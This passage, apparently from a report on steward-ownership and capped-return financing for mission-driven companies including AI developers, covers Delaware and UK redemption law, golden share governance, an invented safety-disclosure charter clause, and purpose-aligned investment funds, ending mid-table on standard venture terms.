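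The defendants won at trial after a four-year case. Laster (2020), in *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corporation, et al*, found that saving up cash had given Oak Hill a unique benefit, so the defendants had to prove that the policy was entirely fair. They showed that competition, above all from Google, had caused the decline and that reinvesting the profits would not have created value for the common stockholders. Directors can therefore build up cash for a redemption, but they should have evidence that the business has no better use for it.

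Oak Hill controlled ODN, but a purpose-aligned fund without votes could not impose such a policy. The fund would more likely complain that the board keeps too much cash in the business, and Laster's reasoning would tend to help the board. In a PBC, the directors would also have to weigh the public benefit. It is less clear how the duty would apply if every investor's claim had a cap, because the ODN opinions are based on the assumption that somebody owns whatever is left after the contractual claims.

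Buybacks can also change who controls a company, because retiring voting shares gives the remaining ones more weight. In *Strassburger v. Earley* (2000), Ridgewood Properties had bought out its two largest stockholders, which left its president, previously a small holder, with a majority. The Court of Chancery found a breach of the duty of loyalty. Directors may not use company money to buy back shares for the sole or primary purpose of keeping themselves or their allies in control. A buyback made for a genuine business reason can stand even if it also strengthens their position.

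This rule is awkward for shares designed to preserve stewards' control, because an investor challenging a buyback could cite the company's own documents as evidence of the buyback's purpose. The risk is small when the company redeems non-voting shares, like Sharetribe's C-shares, because the balance of votes stays the same. It is greater when the board buys out a dissenting steward, or an investor whose approval it needs for a major step.

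A redemption that the charter requires on a set date or event, such as taking back a steward's voting share at par when the steward leaves, should be easier to defend than one the board chooses to make during a dispute. When the charter requires the redemption, the directors are carrying out terms that the holder accepted when buying the share. With a call right, the directors choose when to redeem, and they would be wise to record a business reason. Thomas thinks that some standard terms of American steward-owned companies may be unenforceable in Delaware, but that lawyers could readily adjust them. He also counts the entrenchment of managers among the model's weaknesses, and this may remain even after the legal problem is solved.

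### Stricter rules in the United Kingdom

British companies can issue redeemable shares on similar terms, but they have less freedom in how they fund redemptions. A company typically needs distributable profits at least equal to the redemption price, according to the law firm DWF's *Redemption rights in venture capital transactions* (2025). Under the Companies Act 2006, these are its accumulated realised profits minus its accumulated realised losses, so a company that loses £80 million in its early years and then earns £20 million still has none. A revaluation like the one Smith's relied on would generally not help, because a gain on something the company still owns is unrealised.

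A company can also fund a buyback by issuing new shares, but for capped shares the proceeds cover only part of the price. If investors paid £1 million and are due £5 million, new shares can in general fund only the original £1 million, and the other £4 million must come from distributable profits. A private company may pay out of capital instead if it follows a procedure that includes a solvency statement from the directors, an auditor's report and a special resolution of the shareholders.

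An investor has few remedies if the company fails to redeem its shares. The company is not liable for damages, and a court will not order it to redeem if it lacks the distributable profits. DWF suggests that the company's articles, the British counterpart of a charter, could require the company to redeem the shares as soon as it can pay, and restrict dividends until then. A block on dividends suits a stewardship commitment well because it puts some pressure on the company without giving the investor any control, though it would have little effect on a company that never meant to pay dividends.

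### High valuations and little spare cash

A leading AI developer in Delaware would probably find it easy to show a surplus, but harder to show that it has the cash for a buyback. Investors may value it at many times the net assets on its books, and Klang allows the board to look beyond book value. However, the board should not simply adopt the price from the last funding round. In ThoughtWorks, Laster warned that a valuation built on projections may have little to do with what a company could borrow or its creditors could recover.

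Investors value Anthropic very highly, for example, but it has also committed to large payments for computing power in future years, and the cash it needs for those payments is not available for redemptions. Anthropic is not known to owe any redemptions of this kind.

In the ODN case, Laster asked whether the redemptions had left the company enough resources to operate "for the foreseeable future". A board applying that test would have to consider the company's spending commitments, including those not yet recorded as debts on its balance sheet. If those commitments were on Anthropic's scale, the board could easily justify redeeming very little, even if the company held billions from its latest investors.

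An AI developer's investors could reasonably reply that, if it keeps building data centres after its redemptions fall due, it looks more like the company in a 1942 New Jersey case than like ThoughtWorks. In that case, directors had spent more than the redemption price on expansion, and the court made the company take steps to redeem. Laster contrasted the two, stressing that ThoughtWorks had not spent plentiful cash on other things instead of redeeming. The developer would answer that without the computing power it would soon have no business left to fund redemptions, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

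A redemption schedule tied to earnings avoids most of this argument, because the company owes nothing until it has earnings. The surplus test still applies in the first profitable years, when accumulated losses may exceed everything investors have paid in, so the board may need to revalue the company before making even a small payment.

A company short of cash could also write its charter to let it redeem the shares with other securities, as section 151(b) permits. But if it pays with ordinary common stock, the investor regains an uncapped stake and a reason to want a sale, so the new shares would also need a cap.

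## How voting shares and a veto share protect the commitment

A return cap limits what investors can gain from a company, but it doesn't bind the people who run the company. Stewards who hold all the votes could drop the mission, or give themselves a claim on the profits and sell the business. The charters of Ziel and Creative Action Network guard against a sale with what Thomas calls the golden share model. In 2022 he knew of no other American companies that used it.

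### Who holds each class

| Class | Who may hold it | What it carries | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting common stock | Insiders: founders, directors and staff, and in some cases customers or suppliers | Votes for directors, generally no dividends | Other insiders or the company |
| Non-voting common stock | Directors, staff and other service providers | Capped dividends | Other insiders or the company (Ziel); anyone (Creative Action Network) |
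| Non-voting preferred stock | Investors | Capped payments, and approval of some major steps | Anyone |
| Golden share | A foundation, trust or tax-exempt body that exists to hold such shares | Vetoes only | Another body of the same kind |

The company may need the preferred holders' approval for mergers, public offerings, charter changes and dealings with its insiders. Investors can therefore block a sale but not force one.

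The holder of the golden share can veto:

- a sale or liquidation of the company or its assets
- a change to the public benefit named in the charter
- a change to the rights and restrictions attached to any class of stock
- an amendment that gives votes to outsiders, or a claim on profits to the voting stock

These vetoes also prevent the company from giving up its PBC status. Since 2020, Delaware has otherwise required only a simple majority of the voting shares to do so. The vetoes rule out an IPO of voting stock too, though the company could still offer non-voting preferred stock to the public.

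The Purpose Foundation provides this veto service, and its charter obliges it to refuse a sale or any change that would undermine the separation of votes from dividends. The body that holds a golden share must have no economic beneficiaries, and the people who decide how to use the veto must not profit from their decision. Even if a high price persuades every steward and investor, a buyer still needs the consent of a veto holder who gains nothing from the deal, whereas Snap's founders could sell without such consent.

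### Buying votes back at par

An outsider might instead try to gain control by buying voting shares from individual stewards. To prevent this, the charters also require the company to redeem at par any voting share that passes to someone who is not an eligible insider, just as it does when a steward leaves.

Suppose a steward holds 100,000 voting shares with a par value of one hundredth of a cent each, and a competitor buys them for $5 million. The company takes the shares back for $10, and the competitor loses the rest of the $5 million. Anyone who reads the charter first will decline to buy, so Thomas expects the clause to work mainly as a deterrent. Redemption at par ensures that nobody can make money by selling votes, whereas the price paid to redeem an investor's shares rewards the investor for waiting.

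The limits on redemption apply here too, so a company whose liabilities exceed its assets could not legally pay even the $10. Thomas thinks people seldom buy shares in such companies, but an AI developer may have large losses and still be very attractive to a competitor. In most cases, its board could still revalue the business, as the court allowed in Klang, and find the small surplus it needs.

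### What Delaware courts have accepted

Section 202 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lists the main restrictions that a company may place on the transfer of its shares. The company may require holders to offer their shares to it first, to get its consent before a transfer, or to sell their shares to it. It may also bar certain people or groups from owning the shares, if its choice of whom to bar is "not manifestly unreasonable". The golden share model combines a bar on certain owners with an obligation to sell.

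The restriction binds only people who actually know of it unless the company notes it conspicuously on the share certificate or in an equivalent notice. Shares issued before the company adopted the restriction are exempt unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it. A company that already has many voting stockholders therefore cannot impose redemption at par on those who refuse, which is a reason to adopt the model early.

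Delaware courts also ask whether a restriction has a reasonable purpose, a test that is older than the statute. George Greene received 800 common shares in E.H. Rollins & Sons in exchange for $40,000 of its predecessor's debt, and worked for the company until the end of 1931. In 1938 its directors tried to buy his shares against his will at their asset value, excluding goodwill, under a charter clause that applied to shares not held by employees. The charter's stated reasons were the "harmonious conduct" of the business and the exclusion of unsuitable stockholders.

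In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Greene v. E.H. Rollins Sons, Incorporated*, the judge found the clause unreasonable on the facts before him. The directors could wait until asset values were low and then buy, and no sensible outsider would want shares that the company could take at any time. The company could not convincingly say that it wanted its workers to be its owners, because it exempted anyone who had converted preferred stock into common. The judge rejected the company's attempt to have the case thrown out, but left it free to show at a full hearing that its business needed the restriction. The ruling was therefore narrower than the refusal to enforce the clause that Thomas describes.

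In the other early case, *Tracey v. Franklin* (1949), two stockholders placed their shares in a ten-year voting trust, an arrangement in which trustees cast the votes. They named themselves as trustees and barred each other from selling their interests in the trust. The Supreme Court of Delaware found that the bar's only purpose was to keep ownership in their hands. The agreement mentioned competent management and beneficial policies, but the court thought this too general to justify the bar. It struck down the whole trust because the two would not have made the agreement without the bar.

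A steward-owned PBC is in a better position than either company because its charter names a public benefit that the restriction serves. Greene's shares also carried a claim on profits, whereas a steward who gives up a voting share at par usually loses only the vote. Ziel's charter is more vulnerable where it applies the same rule to non-voting common stock, because an employee who leaves gives up a right to dividends for almost nothing, a worse deal than Greene was offered.

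Courts have since become more tolerant. In *The Capital Group Companies, Inc. v. Armour*, Vice Chancellor Lamb (2005) considered an investment firm that reserved its stock for employees, with a few exceptions, and could buy shares back at a formula price if they passed to anyone else. A director had filed for divorce, and his wife wanted half of the dividends and sale proceeds from his shares. Lamb ruled against her, holding that a restriction need only be a reasonable way to achieve a legitimate corporate purpose, such as aligning employees' interests with the firm's. The challenger must prove that the restriction fails this test.

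Thomas worries that a court might strike down the golden share model's strict ban on transfers because a milder rule would be enough. Lamb's opinion makes that less likely, since he wrote that a restriction need not be the least restrictive one available. But he didn't rule on whether the firm's price was fair, and the wife had repeatedly agreed to the restrictions in writing. He also suggested that the firm might have been unreasonable if it had kept no discretion to allow exceptions, and the golden share charters leave very little. Redemption at par would probably survive a challenge if the shares carry only votes, but no court had tested the model when Thomas wrote.

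He sees less legal risk in the golden share itself, as long as its veto does not cover bankruptcy filings. Federal courts have sometimes refused to enforce vetoes over those filings.

For a company that wants more certainty about transfers, Thomas suggests a right of first refusal. A steward could then sell to an outsider only after offering the company the shares at the same price. Delaware's highest court approved such a clause in 1930, and section 202 now expressly permits it. The drawback is that the company would have to match the outsider's offer, so in the example above it would pay $5 million to keep the votes, instead of $10. If it lacked the surplus or the cash to pay within a reasonable time, the competitor would get the votes. A steward could also become rich by finding a bidder, which defeats much of the point of separating votes from money.

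Section 202 also allows a company to require consent to each transfer, which would cost the company nothing and leave room for the exceptions Lamb thought sensible. But if the board gives the consent, managers choose who may vote on their own jobs, so it would be safer to leave that decision to somebody outside management.

### Managers whom investors cannot remove

The golden share's vetoes cover rare events, but a mission depends mostly on ordinary decisions. Thomas gives the example of a manufacturer that switches to cheaper, dirtier materials. An AI developer could similarly cut its safety testing from three months to three weeks. Neither company would need to change its charter, so the foundation would have nothing to veto. Managers might make such decisions without being greedy, for example to avoid laying off staff in a downturn.

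Investors who object cannot vote the managers out. Thomas cites research on companies with two classes of voting stock, which found that the drawbacks of locking in a founder's control tend to grow over time while the benefits fade. A brilliant founder may be the wrong person to run the company twenty years later. In some steward-owned companies, the stewards choose their own successors, which could prolong the problem.

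Managers can also pay themselves instead of the investors. A dividend has to be shared among all the holders of a class, but the board can give a salary or bonus to anyone it likes. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who set their own pay may have to prove in court that it is entirely fair, unless informed and disinterested stockholders have approved it. In a golden share company, only insiders vote, so the directors could put each pay package to a vote that excludes its recipient and approve one another's pay without asking any investor. Some benefits of control, such as prestige or the chance to pursue a pet project, would not show up in the payroll.

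Finally, the arrangement depends on the holder of the golden share. Thomas found the eligibility rules so strict that perhaps only the Purpose Foundation met them. The foundation could close, change its policies, or raise its fee knowing that its clients had no alternative. If no eligible replacement existed, a company might have to redeem the golden share and so lose its protection.

These concerns seem to have made it harder to raise money. Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, had co-founded the 3D-printing company Shapeways, which raised nearly $50 million while she helped run it. At Ziel she appears to have found only three equity investors in about five years. Many of those she approached did not want to give up their votes. They also doubted that they would earn a return, so the lack of control may explain only part of their reluctance.

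Advocates of steward-ownership reply that outside owners are worse. In a 2019 guide for organic food companies, the Purpose Foundation argues that "absentee owners" cannot feel responsible for a business because they never see how their decisions affect its workers and customers. Stewards, it argues, are involved every day and pass control to successors who share the company's values. This is a fair argument about who is likely to care, but daily involvement and shared values do not give anyone the power to act when a steward stops caring.

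The guide also says that steward-owned companies have higher long-term profit margins and keep their staff longer. Its historical examples are mostly companies owned by foundations or trusts, which can usually vote to replace the directors, whereas the holder of a golden share can only veto decisions. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how well managers perform when nobody outside the company can remove them.

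The advocates have a better answer on pay. In its more recent book, the Purpose Foundation describes a "capital lock", under which the people in control get none of the company's wealth beyond market-level pay for their work. At an AI developer this would be a loose limit, because competitors offer leading researchers enormous sums. Ernst Abbe, who set up the foundation that owns Zeiss, wrote a firmer rule that capped salaries at twelve times what the lowest-paid worker earned after two years at the company. A modern charter could include a similar ratio, which an auditor could check.

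Other forms of steward-ownership give outsiders more power. In its *Deep dive*, Open Collective, which runs a fundraising platform for community groups, compared a golden share with a perpetual purpose trust. Such a trust holds at least 51 percent of the company for a stated purpose. Under Open Collective's plan, its users, staff and funders would elect a committee to choose the directors, and an outside "trust enforcer" would block a sale or a departure from the purpose. This addresses entrenchment more directly than a golden share, because people other than the managers could replace the board. Open Collective conceded that a small committee could never fully represent its worldwide community.

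### Giving investors conditional rights

Thomas would keep the golden share but give investors some power if the company neglects its mission. His main proposal uses impact metrics, which measure a company's social or environmental results. Lenders already write them into loan agreements, for example by lowering the interest rate when a borrower meets a target. Thomas would write them into the company's governing documents to protect every preferred shareholder, not only those skilled enough to negotiate a contract.

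If the company missed its targets, preferred holders could demand faster redemption, vote in the next election of directors, or both. An independent expert would judge whether the company had missed a target. Redemption would require a majority vote of the preferred holders and would happen over time, so that one unhappy investor could not drain the company of cash. Thomas suggests putting the voting right in the bylaws, but he notes that Delaware requires the charter to set out the rights of each class. The charter is therefore the safer place for the voting right.

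His second, simpler proposal is to add executive pay to the list of decisions that need the preferred holders' approval. This would restrain managers who overpay themselves, but it would also let investors hold up a pay package until managers agreed to something else, such as an earlier product launch. Requiring approval only for pay above a fixed ratio would reduce that risk.

Thomas's remaining proposal would end the dependence on a single foundation. The company would issue the golden share to a founder, who would immediately transfer its voting rights to a trustee under a permanent and irrevocable voting trust. The trustee would have to refuse every sale or amendment covered by the veto. If the trustee died or resigned, the company would have to appoint another. Any stockholder, acting alone, could sue to enforce these duties.

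Delaware has set no time limit on voting trusts since 1994, but the agreement should still account for Tracey. It should state how the trust benefits the company and provide that the rest of the agreement remains in force if a court strikes out one clause. A trustee with no discretion has to refuse sensible amendments as well as harmful ones.

### An invented trigger for an AI company

Metrics are easier to write for a manufacturer, which can weigh the biodegradable material in its products, than for a company whose mission is to develop AI safely. No single measurement captures safety, but a charter can require a specific action that an auditor can check. The following clause, and the events that follow from it, are an invented illustration:

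> At least 14 days before anyone outside the company can use a new model, the company must publish the model's results on every test in Schedule A, including those it failed.

Schedule A lists the tests in advance, so managers cannot pick the flattering ones afterwards. The golden shareholder appoints an auditor, who checks only the date and whether any results are missing. After a first miss, a majority of the preferred holders can double the redemption rate for a year. After a second miss within two years, the preferred holders get a vote in the next election of directors.

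The hypothetical company raised $10 million and owes its investors $50 million, payable from 30 percent of its earnings. It has earned $20 million a year since year 6. In year 7 it hears that a competitor is about to launch a new model, so it releases its own at once and publishes the test results three weeks later. The auditor certifies that the company missed its commitment, and the preferred holders vote to double the rate.

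In year 8 the company pays them $12 million instead of $6 million, and finishes paying in year 13 instead of year 14. It still pays $50 million in total, because the return cap has not changed. The only penalty is going without $6 million for a few years, and managers may accept that to beat a competitor. If the company had missed the deadline in year 3, before it had any earnings, there would have been no penalty.

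The vote is therefore the more serious threat, if investors have enough votes to win it. Suppose the stewards hold 10 million voting shares and the investors hold 2 million preferred shares, as in Thomas's example. After a second miss, the investors would have one sixth of the votes and could not remove anyone. Thomas's solution is to issue the founders 1 million shares at the start instead, which makes almost no financial difference to them. The investors would then have two thirds of the votes in that one election. To stop them from installing directors who want even faster releases, the charter could limit the candidates to people nominated by a staff council.

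The company has to include all this in its charter before it issues the golden share, because the foundation would have to veto any later amendment that gave votes to outsiders, even one meant to protect the mission.

Managers could publish alarming test results on time, release the model anyway, and still comply with the clause. They could also use a dangerous model only inside the company, where the clause doesn't apply. A rule requiring the model to pass the tests would be stronger, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a pass, and the tests would quickly go out of date. Thomas would let the company change its metrics with majority approval from both the voting stockholders and the preferred holders, and Schedule A would need a similar procedure.

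The investors may not want to punish an early release, because they are paid from earnings and a successful launch repays them sooner. A purpose-aligned fund might use its vote to defend the commitment, but an investor who cares mainly about repayment has a reason to re-elect the directors who broke it. An AI company could avoid this conflict by giving the emergency vote to people with no claim on its profits, much as Anthropic lets a trust appoint directors.

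## How purpose-aligned funds raise and invest money

A fund that buys redeemable shares has its own investors, and it can accept a return cap only if they accept the limit on their returns. In a conventional venture fund, the investors are mostly pension funds, endowments, insurers and rich families. They promise a sum at the start, and the managers draw on it as they find companies to back. The managers usually charge about 2 percent of the fund each year and keep 20 percent of the profits.

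Funds usually last ten years, and many can extend that by two. ImpactAlpha's *Redeeming the exit*, a 2026 guest article by Laurie Felker Jones of True Wealth Ventures, reports that many mission-minded venture funds are now in the second half of that period and are taking a long time to turn their stakes into cash.

### Twenty stakes and one large winner

Venture managers often count on a single big success, as Shen (2021) explains. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies.

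| Companies | What each returns | Total without a cap | Total with a 5x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 7 | 2x | $14 million | $14 million |
| 2 | 5x | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | 50x | $50 million | $5 million |
| **20** | | **$74 million** | **$29 million** |

The cap costs the fund $45 million, all from one company. If the fund invests everything on the first day and receives all its proceeds after ten years, it earns about 14 percent a year without the cap and about 4 percent with it.

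That is before costs. The managers must raise $25 million to have $20 million left to invest after ten years of 2 percent annual fees. After the managers also take a fifth of the profits, investors earn about 10 percent a year without the cap and about 1 percent with it. Few pension funds would accept the risk of investing in start-ups for a 1 percent return.

Christian Schad, a co-founder of the German climate investor Planet A, told Purpose (2021) that a classic venture investment must have the potential to repay the whole fund, and more, by itself. In the example, only the fifty-fold winner does this. Under the cap, no company could, because each can return at most $5 million, a quarter of what the fund invested.

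Schad also wondered whether investors cause part of the high failure rate by pushing small companies to grow extremely fast. With less pressure, more companies might survive, and the fund would not need such a large winner.

In the example, a fund with a 5x cap would reach the $74 million needed for a venture return only if nine of the ten failures paid the full cap instead of nothing. That is hard to imagine for a group of young start-ups. The cap does leave room for a modest return. A fund whose investors want only 5 percent a year before costs needs about $33 million, which it would reach if two of the ten failures had returned 2x.

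Nobody knows whether steward-owned start-ups fail less often than others. Schad said there were no reliable data, and that Planet A had set aside only a small percentage of its money for what he called experiments with such companies.

### Purpose Evergreen Capital

Purpose Evergreen Capital (PEC), the Purpose group's fund for established businesses, raised its money from investors who expect lower returns than private equity investors do. In *Kapital für die Hidden Champions*, Steuernagel, who helped build the fund, writes that PEC aims to pay its investors a dividend of 3 to 5 percent a year, while a private equity fund aims for the largest possible gain in value. He recalls that people kept asking who would invest on such terms. By about 2021, PEC had raised roughly €30 million.

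Purpose reports the same €30 million on the fund's undated page, raised from around 20 investors, including the BMW Foundation and entrepreneurs who have put their own companies into steward-ownership. That averages about €1.5 million each, so PEC depends on a few investors who already like steward-ownership.

PEC is itself steward-owned. Its managing partners control it as trustees and have no right to dividends, so they don't get the usual fifth of the profits and have no personal reason to push a company towards a sale. According to Purpose Foundation and RSF Social Finance's *State of Alternative Ownership in the US* (2019), the group designed both of its funds to earn low returns so that mission-driven companies could afford the funding.

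Because PEC is an evergreen fund, its contracts with companies can run for 8 to 13 years, which would be awkward for a ten-year fund that spends its first few years choosing investments. Reinvesting repayments can also raise the total, but only if companies pay quickly, which Sharetribe has not done. If the capped fund in the example received its $29 million after five years and reinvested it with the same result, it would have about $42 million after ten.

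PEC invests between €0.5 million and €5 million per investment, through non-voting shares, subordinated loans (which rank behind a company's other debts) or silent partnerships, in which the investor shares in the profits but has no say. It usually agrees on an interest or dividend rate based on the sum invested instead of negotiating a valuation. The company can buy PEC out in stages.

All this is easier because PEC looks for businesses that are already profitable, or nearly so, and so mostly avoids companies that fail. Its money often buys out departing owners instead of funding new products. One example is Arche Naturprodukte, a German importer of organic Asian foods. Its owners wanted to sell, and gave its chief executive, Stefan Schmidt, one year to buy it before anyone else could. PEC invested through a silent partnership that paid fixed interest and a share of profits. In December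 2018 Schmidt set up a steward-owned company, which then bought the old one.

Steuernagel names four other companies that PEC had helped by then: a mail-order retailer, a Dutch provider of psychiatric care at home, and organic food wholesalers in Italy and the United States. None resembles the 20 start-ups in the example. PEC's experience is some evidence of whether investors will give up votes and accept low returns from an established business, but very little evidence of whether a cap can work when half the companies fail.

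Steuernagel gives PEC's dividend target but doesn't report what PEC has paid. Equal Exchange, an American coffee cooperative, has a longer history of selling non-voting shares directly to investors. Its target dividend is 5 percent a year, and it paid between 3 and 8 percent a year from 1989 to 2019. By 2019 it had raised more than $16 million from over 600 people and institutions. Some investors will accept such returns for decades, at least from a profitable coffee company.

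### Purpose Ventures and its start-ups

Purpose Ventures is closer to the 20-stake example because it backs companies at an early stage or in their first large funding round. Purpose describes it as another evergreen fund that takes no voting stock. All its investments lead to a structured exit, a planned way to repay investors without a sale or an IPO. Most have a fixed rate of return or a fixed multiple, but the fund sets no minimum return. Its page doesn't list its size or results.

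Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) lists three companies that Purpose Ventures has invested in since 2021, in rounds that totalled €5.8 million. That figure includes money from all investors, so the fund's own share must be smaller. The list is incomplete, because Purpose Ventures has backed at least six companies, counting Sharetribe and the two below.

One of them, Wildplastic, collects plastic waste from beaches and illegal dumps and makes it into bags. Purpose's *Wildplastic Case Study* describes two investments. In 2019 Purpose Ventures lent the company €75,000, which could later convert only into non-voting shares or new debt. In 2021 Purpose Ventures, Planet A and two other investors together lent a further €600,000, while a German bank, GLS, lent €500,000 on ordinary terms.

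Wildplastic is due to pay its four investors 3.5 times their money. It should pay half of the original sum after six years, the same amount again after eight, and the rest after ten. It pays only if it has the cash and can stay solvent, and the final amount goes up if it misses a payment. If everything goes to plan, the investors earn about 15 percent a year. The first payment is due in 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the arrangement works.

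That 15 percent has to make up for the loans that fail. If a fund made 20 equal loans on these terms, and ten borrowers repaid in full while ten paid nothing, it would earn about 6 percent a year before costs. It would get its money back if six or more borrowers repaid in full. An investor who thinks like PEC's investors could tolerate these results, but a conventional venture investor would reject them.

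The other company, Stapelstein, repaid Purpose Ventures unusually fast. It makes coloured foam stones for children to stack and climb on. Its founder had given two early investors a third of the votes each, and when the company became profitable in 2019, they outvoted him and demanded dividends. Stapelstein bought out the first that year and the second in 2022, at ten times the price it could have paid eighteen months earlier. According to Purpose's *Stapelstein Case Study*, both Purpose funds bought redeemable shares to help pay for this, on condition that Stapelstein became steward-owned within months.

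Stapelstein redeemed Purpose Ventures' shares in July 2023. The case study doesn't give the price, so the fund's return is unknown. PEC's shares earn a basic dividend for as long as it holds them, and the company that issued them adds any unpaid dividends to the redemption price. Suppose PEC had invested €1 million at 5 percent (the real rate is unpublished) and after eight years had received €250,000 of the €400,000 due. Stapelstein would redeem the shares for €1.15 million. Late dividends earn no interest, so PEC loses a little from each delay.

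A company that had failed and repaid nobody would be less likely to get a case study from Purpose.

### American lenders and small funds

PEC's American investment was in Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor in the Pacific Northwest. When the company wanted to move its shares into a purpose trust in 2018, it had to buy out 45 founding farmers and employees and a retirement plan that held shares for more than 200 staff. RSF Social Finance, a lender now called Regenerative Social Finance, supplied $10 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Financing the future of perpetual purpose trusts*, which RSF's head of credit co-wrote. PEC and others bought non-voting shares alongside RSF.

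This division of work makes sense because RSF gets interest and repayment on set dates and doesn't need any borrower to be very successful, while the shareholders bear the risk of bad years. That one loan was also more than a quarter the size of PEC's fund. But a lender like RSF needs a borrower with steady income, and the other purpose-trust loan the article describes was only $1 million, to an investment adviser in 2023.

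The best American evidence on younger companies comes from the Capital Access Lab, which looked for funds willing to finance founders whom banks and venture capitalists tend to overlook. The Kauffman Foundation, a charity that supports entrepreneurs, began sponsoring the Lab in 2019. The Lab expected 20 to 40 applications, received almost 150, and chose five funds in 2020. Toniic Institute's *Emergence of New Capital Providers* later surveyed 20 of the applicants.

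Three quarters of those funds used investments whose payments depend on how the company performs, typically a percentage of revenue every month or quarter. They generally capped returns at two to three times the investment, well below the 5x in the example, yet on average they hoped to earn 15 percent a year. They can aim that high because companies start paying them almost immediately. An investor who receives three times the investment in equal yearly payments over ten years earns about 27 percent a year, compared with less than 12 percent if the whole sum arrives at the end. Even if half the companies paid nothing, a fund with yearly payments would earn about 8 percent a year.

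A company needs revenue from the start to pay this way. The typical fund in the survey wanted annual revenue of at least $300,000 to $400,000, with gross margins of 30 to 40 percent.

Most of these funds are very small, and half aimed to raise less than $10 million. At that size, the usual 2 percent management fee brings in less than $200,000 a year to pay for staff, lawyers and accounting. Many funds could exist only as a side project of a charity or business programme that covered those costs. Unfamiliar contracts add to the legal bills, but the Kauffman Foundation's *Term Sheets & Agreements* collects examples that new funds can copy.

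The survey covers return caps more than stewardship commitments. The surveyed funds wanted to reach neglected founders, and a founder who has paid off such an investor may be free to sell the company immediately. Purpose's funds require steward-ownership as well as a limited return.

### When the fund's own investors want their money

When companies are slow to pay a fund, the first effect on its investors is a smaller dividend. PEC needs €1.2 million a year to pay a 4 percent dividend on €30 million. If a third of its money is in companies that pay nothing that year, the others have to pay 6 percent, plus enough to cover the fund's running costs. PEC's dividend of 3 to 5 percent is only a target, so it can pay less without breaking a promise.

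Getting the original investment back is harder, because PEC will never close and share out its assets. The Purpose Foundation and RSF report describes a secondary market, run by GLS Bank, where investors can sell their PEC shares to one another after a holding period. A sale takes no cash out of the fund and does not affect the portfolio companies, but the seller has to find a buyer. In a bad year, several of the 20 investors might want to leave, and they may find buyers only at a large discount.

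Steuernagel writes that investors can sell without PEC having to close, in a German phrase that could mean selling shares in PEC or selling them back to PEC. Only a sale back to PEC would use the fund's money. If contracts last about ten years and are spread evenly, PEC's companies would repay roughly €3 million a year, enough to buy back the shares of two average investors. If five sold their shares back at once, PEC would owe them €7.5 million and would have to make no new investments for two and a half years.

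It could not speed this up by calling in its investments. PEC has a put right on its Stapelstein shares, for example, but can exercise it only if Stapelstein can afford to pay.

Larger evergreen funds, which have nothing to do with stewardship, have the same problem. Their investors can typically give notice and redeem at net asset value, the estimated worth of the fund's holdings after its debts, subject to limits that protect the fund's cash, according to the law firm Macfarlanes (2026). Partners Group, a Swiss private equity firm, had to use such a limit in 2026. Investors asked to withdraw 9.8 percent of one $8.6 billion fund, but the fund allowed only 5 percent a quarter, according to *Partners Group's Liquidity Challenges and What They Mean for Investors* (Miller, 2026). Partners Group's own shares fell by as much as 17 percent in a day.

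By October the firm wanted to split its flagship fund to separate the investors who were staying from those who wanted to leave (Hatziiosifidis, 2026, *Partners Group*). Without some separation, every investor has a reason to leave early. Those who leave first can take the cash and the easily sold assets, leaving the rest to those who stay, and they also get more than their fair share if the managers have overvalued the fund.

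A purpose-aligned fund can reduce this danger by promising less. It could let a departing investor stop contributing to new investments and receive a share of the payments from old ones as they arrive. Macfarlanes describes similar run-off arrangements in evergreen credit funds. These arrangements suit redeemable shares because the fund owes its investors money only when the companies have paid it. The investor may wait 13 years or more, so the fund should explain this clearly before taking the money. The fund could instead keep a cash reserve, but a fund that aims for a return of 3 to 5 percent cannot hold much idle cash.

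### How little of this money could reach an AI developer

Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026. PEC's €30 million is about a thousandth of that, and the €250 million that the Purpose Foundation estimates it has brought to steward-owned companies since it began is about 1 percent.

The type of business can be an obstacle, as well as size. Felker Jones thinks redeemable shares work best for companies that can become profitable within three to five years, with margins of around 40 percent and growth of around 50 percent a year. She considers them a poor fit for companies that need a lot of capital before they have revenue, take many years to develop their products, or depend on a few very large but very uncertain successes for their return. A new developer of large AI models could easily have all three problems. A small company that sells a safety-testing tool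 to other businesses might have none of them, so Purpose Ventures or one of the American funds could reasonably finance it.

Charitable money could make larger funds possible. Kauffman paid for part of the Capital Access Lab through a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money donors have already given away, and Felker Jones is designing a fund to attract more of this money. Donors cannot keep the profits, so a cap on returns does not reduce their personal wealth, but it does leave them less to give to other causes.

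Some wealthy investors back AI companies because they worry about safety. The best known is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has funded research on the dangers of AI for many years. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Neither he nor Anthropic has announced a cap on what he can earn from the investment. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 for start-ups that work on safety. It invests through SAFEs, standard contracts that turn into shares at a later funding round.

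A SAFE often has a "valuation cap", which helps the investor by limiting the price at which the investment turns into shares. If the company's value has risen above the cap, the investor gets more shares than they would without it. The valuation cap does not limit how much the investor can earn from those shares, though it is easily mistaken for a return cap.

Both men choose companies by mission, which is different from accepting a limited return. They may have a good reason not to accept one. If Tallinn would spend his gains on safety research and the company would spend the same money on faster chips, capping his return could make the world less safe. But this argument depends on what each investor does with the money, which a company cannot check in advance for everyone who buys its shares. An investor who plans to spend his gains on safety also still has an interest in a high valuation.

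The first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, in 2019, did accept a cap of 100 times their investment. That cap would have cost the fund with 20 stakes nothing, since its best company returned only 50 times. The OpenAI investors' consent is therefore weak evidence that investors in an AI developer would accept a cap of five times, let alone PEC's few percent a year. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds company shares for public purposes, differs from a fund that invests on capped terms.

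## Fitting redeemable shares into a venture financing round

Purpose-aligned funds are small, so an AI company that starts with their money will probably need venture capital later. The venture firm will set out its proposed terms in a term sheet, and most of them will be standard. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) cites research showing that 85 percent of start-up charters filed in 2022 followed the model published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade group. Some standard terms are compatible with a stewardship commitment, but others defeat it.

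### The standard clauses

NVCA's *Term Sheet* (2019) offers several versions of many clauses and leaves most of the numbers blank. These are the clauses that matter most.

| Clause | What investors usually get | Effect on a stewardship commitment |
|---|---|---|
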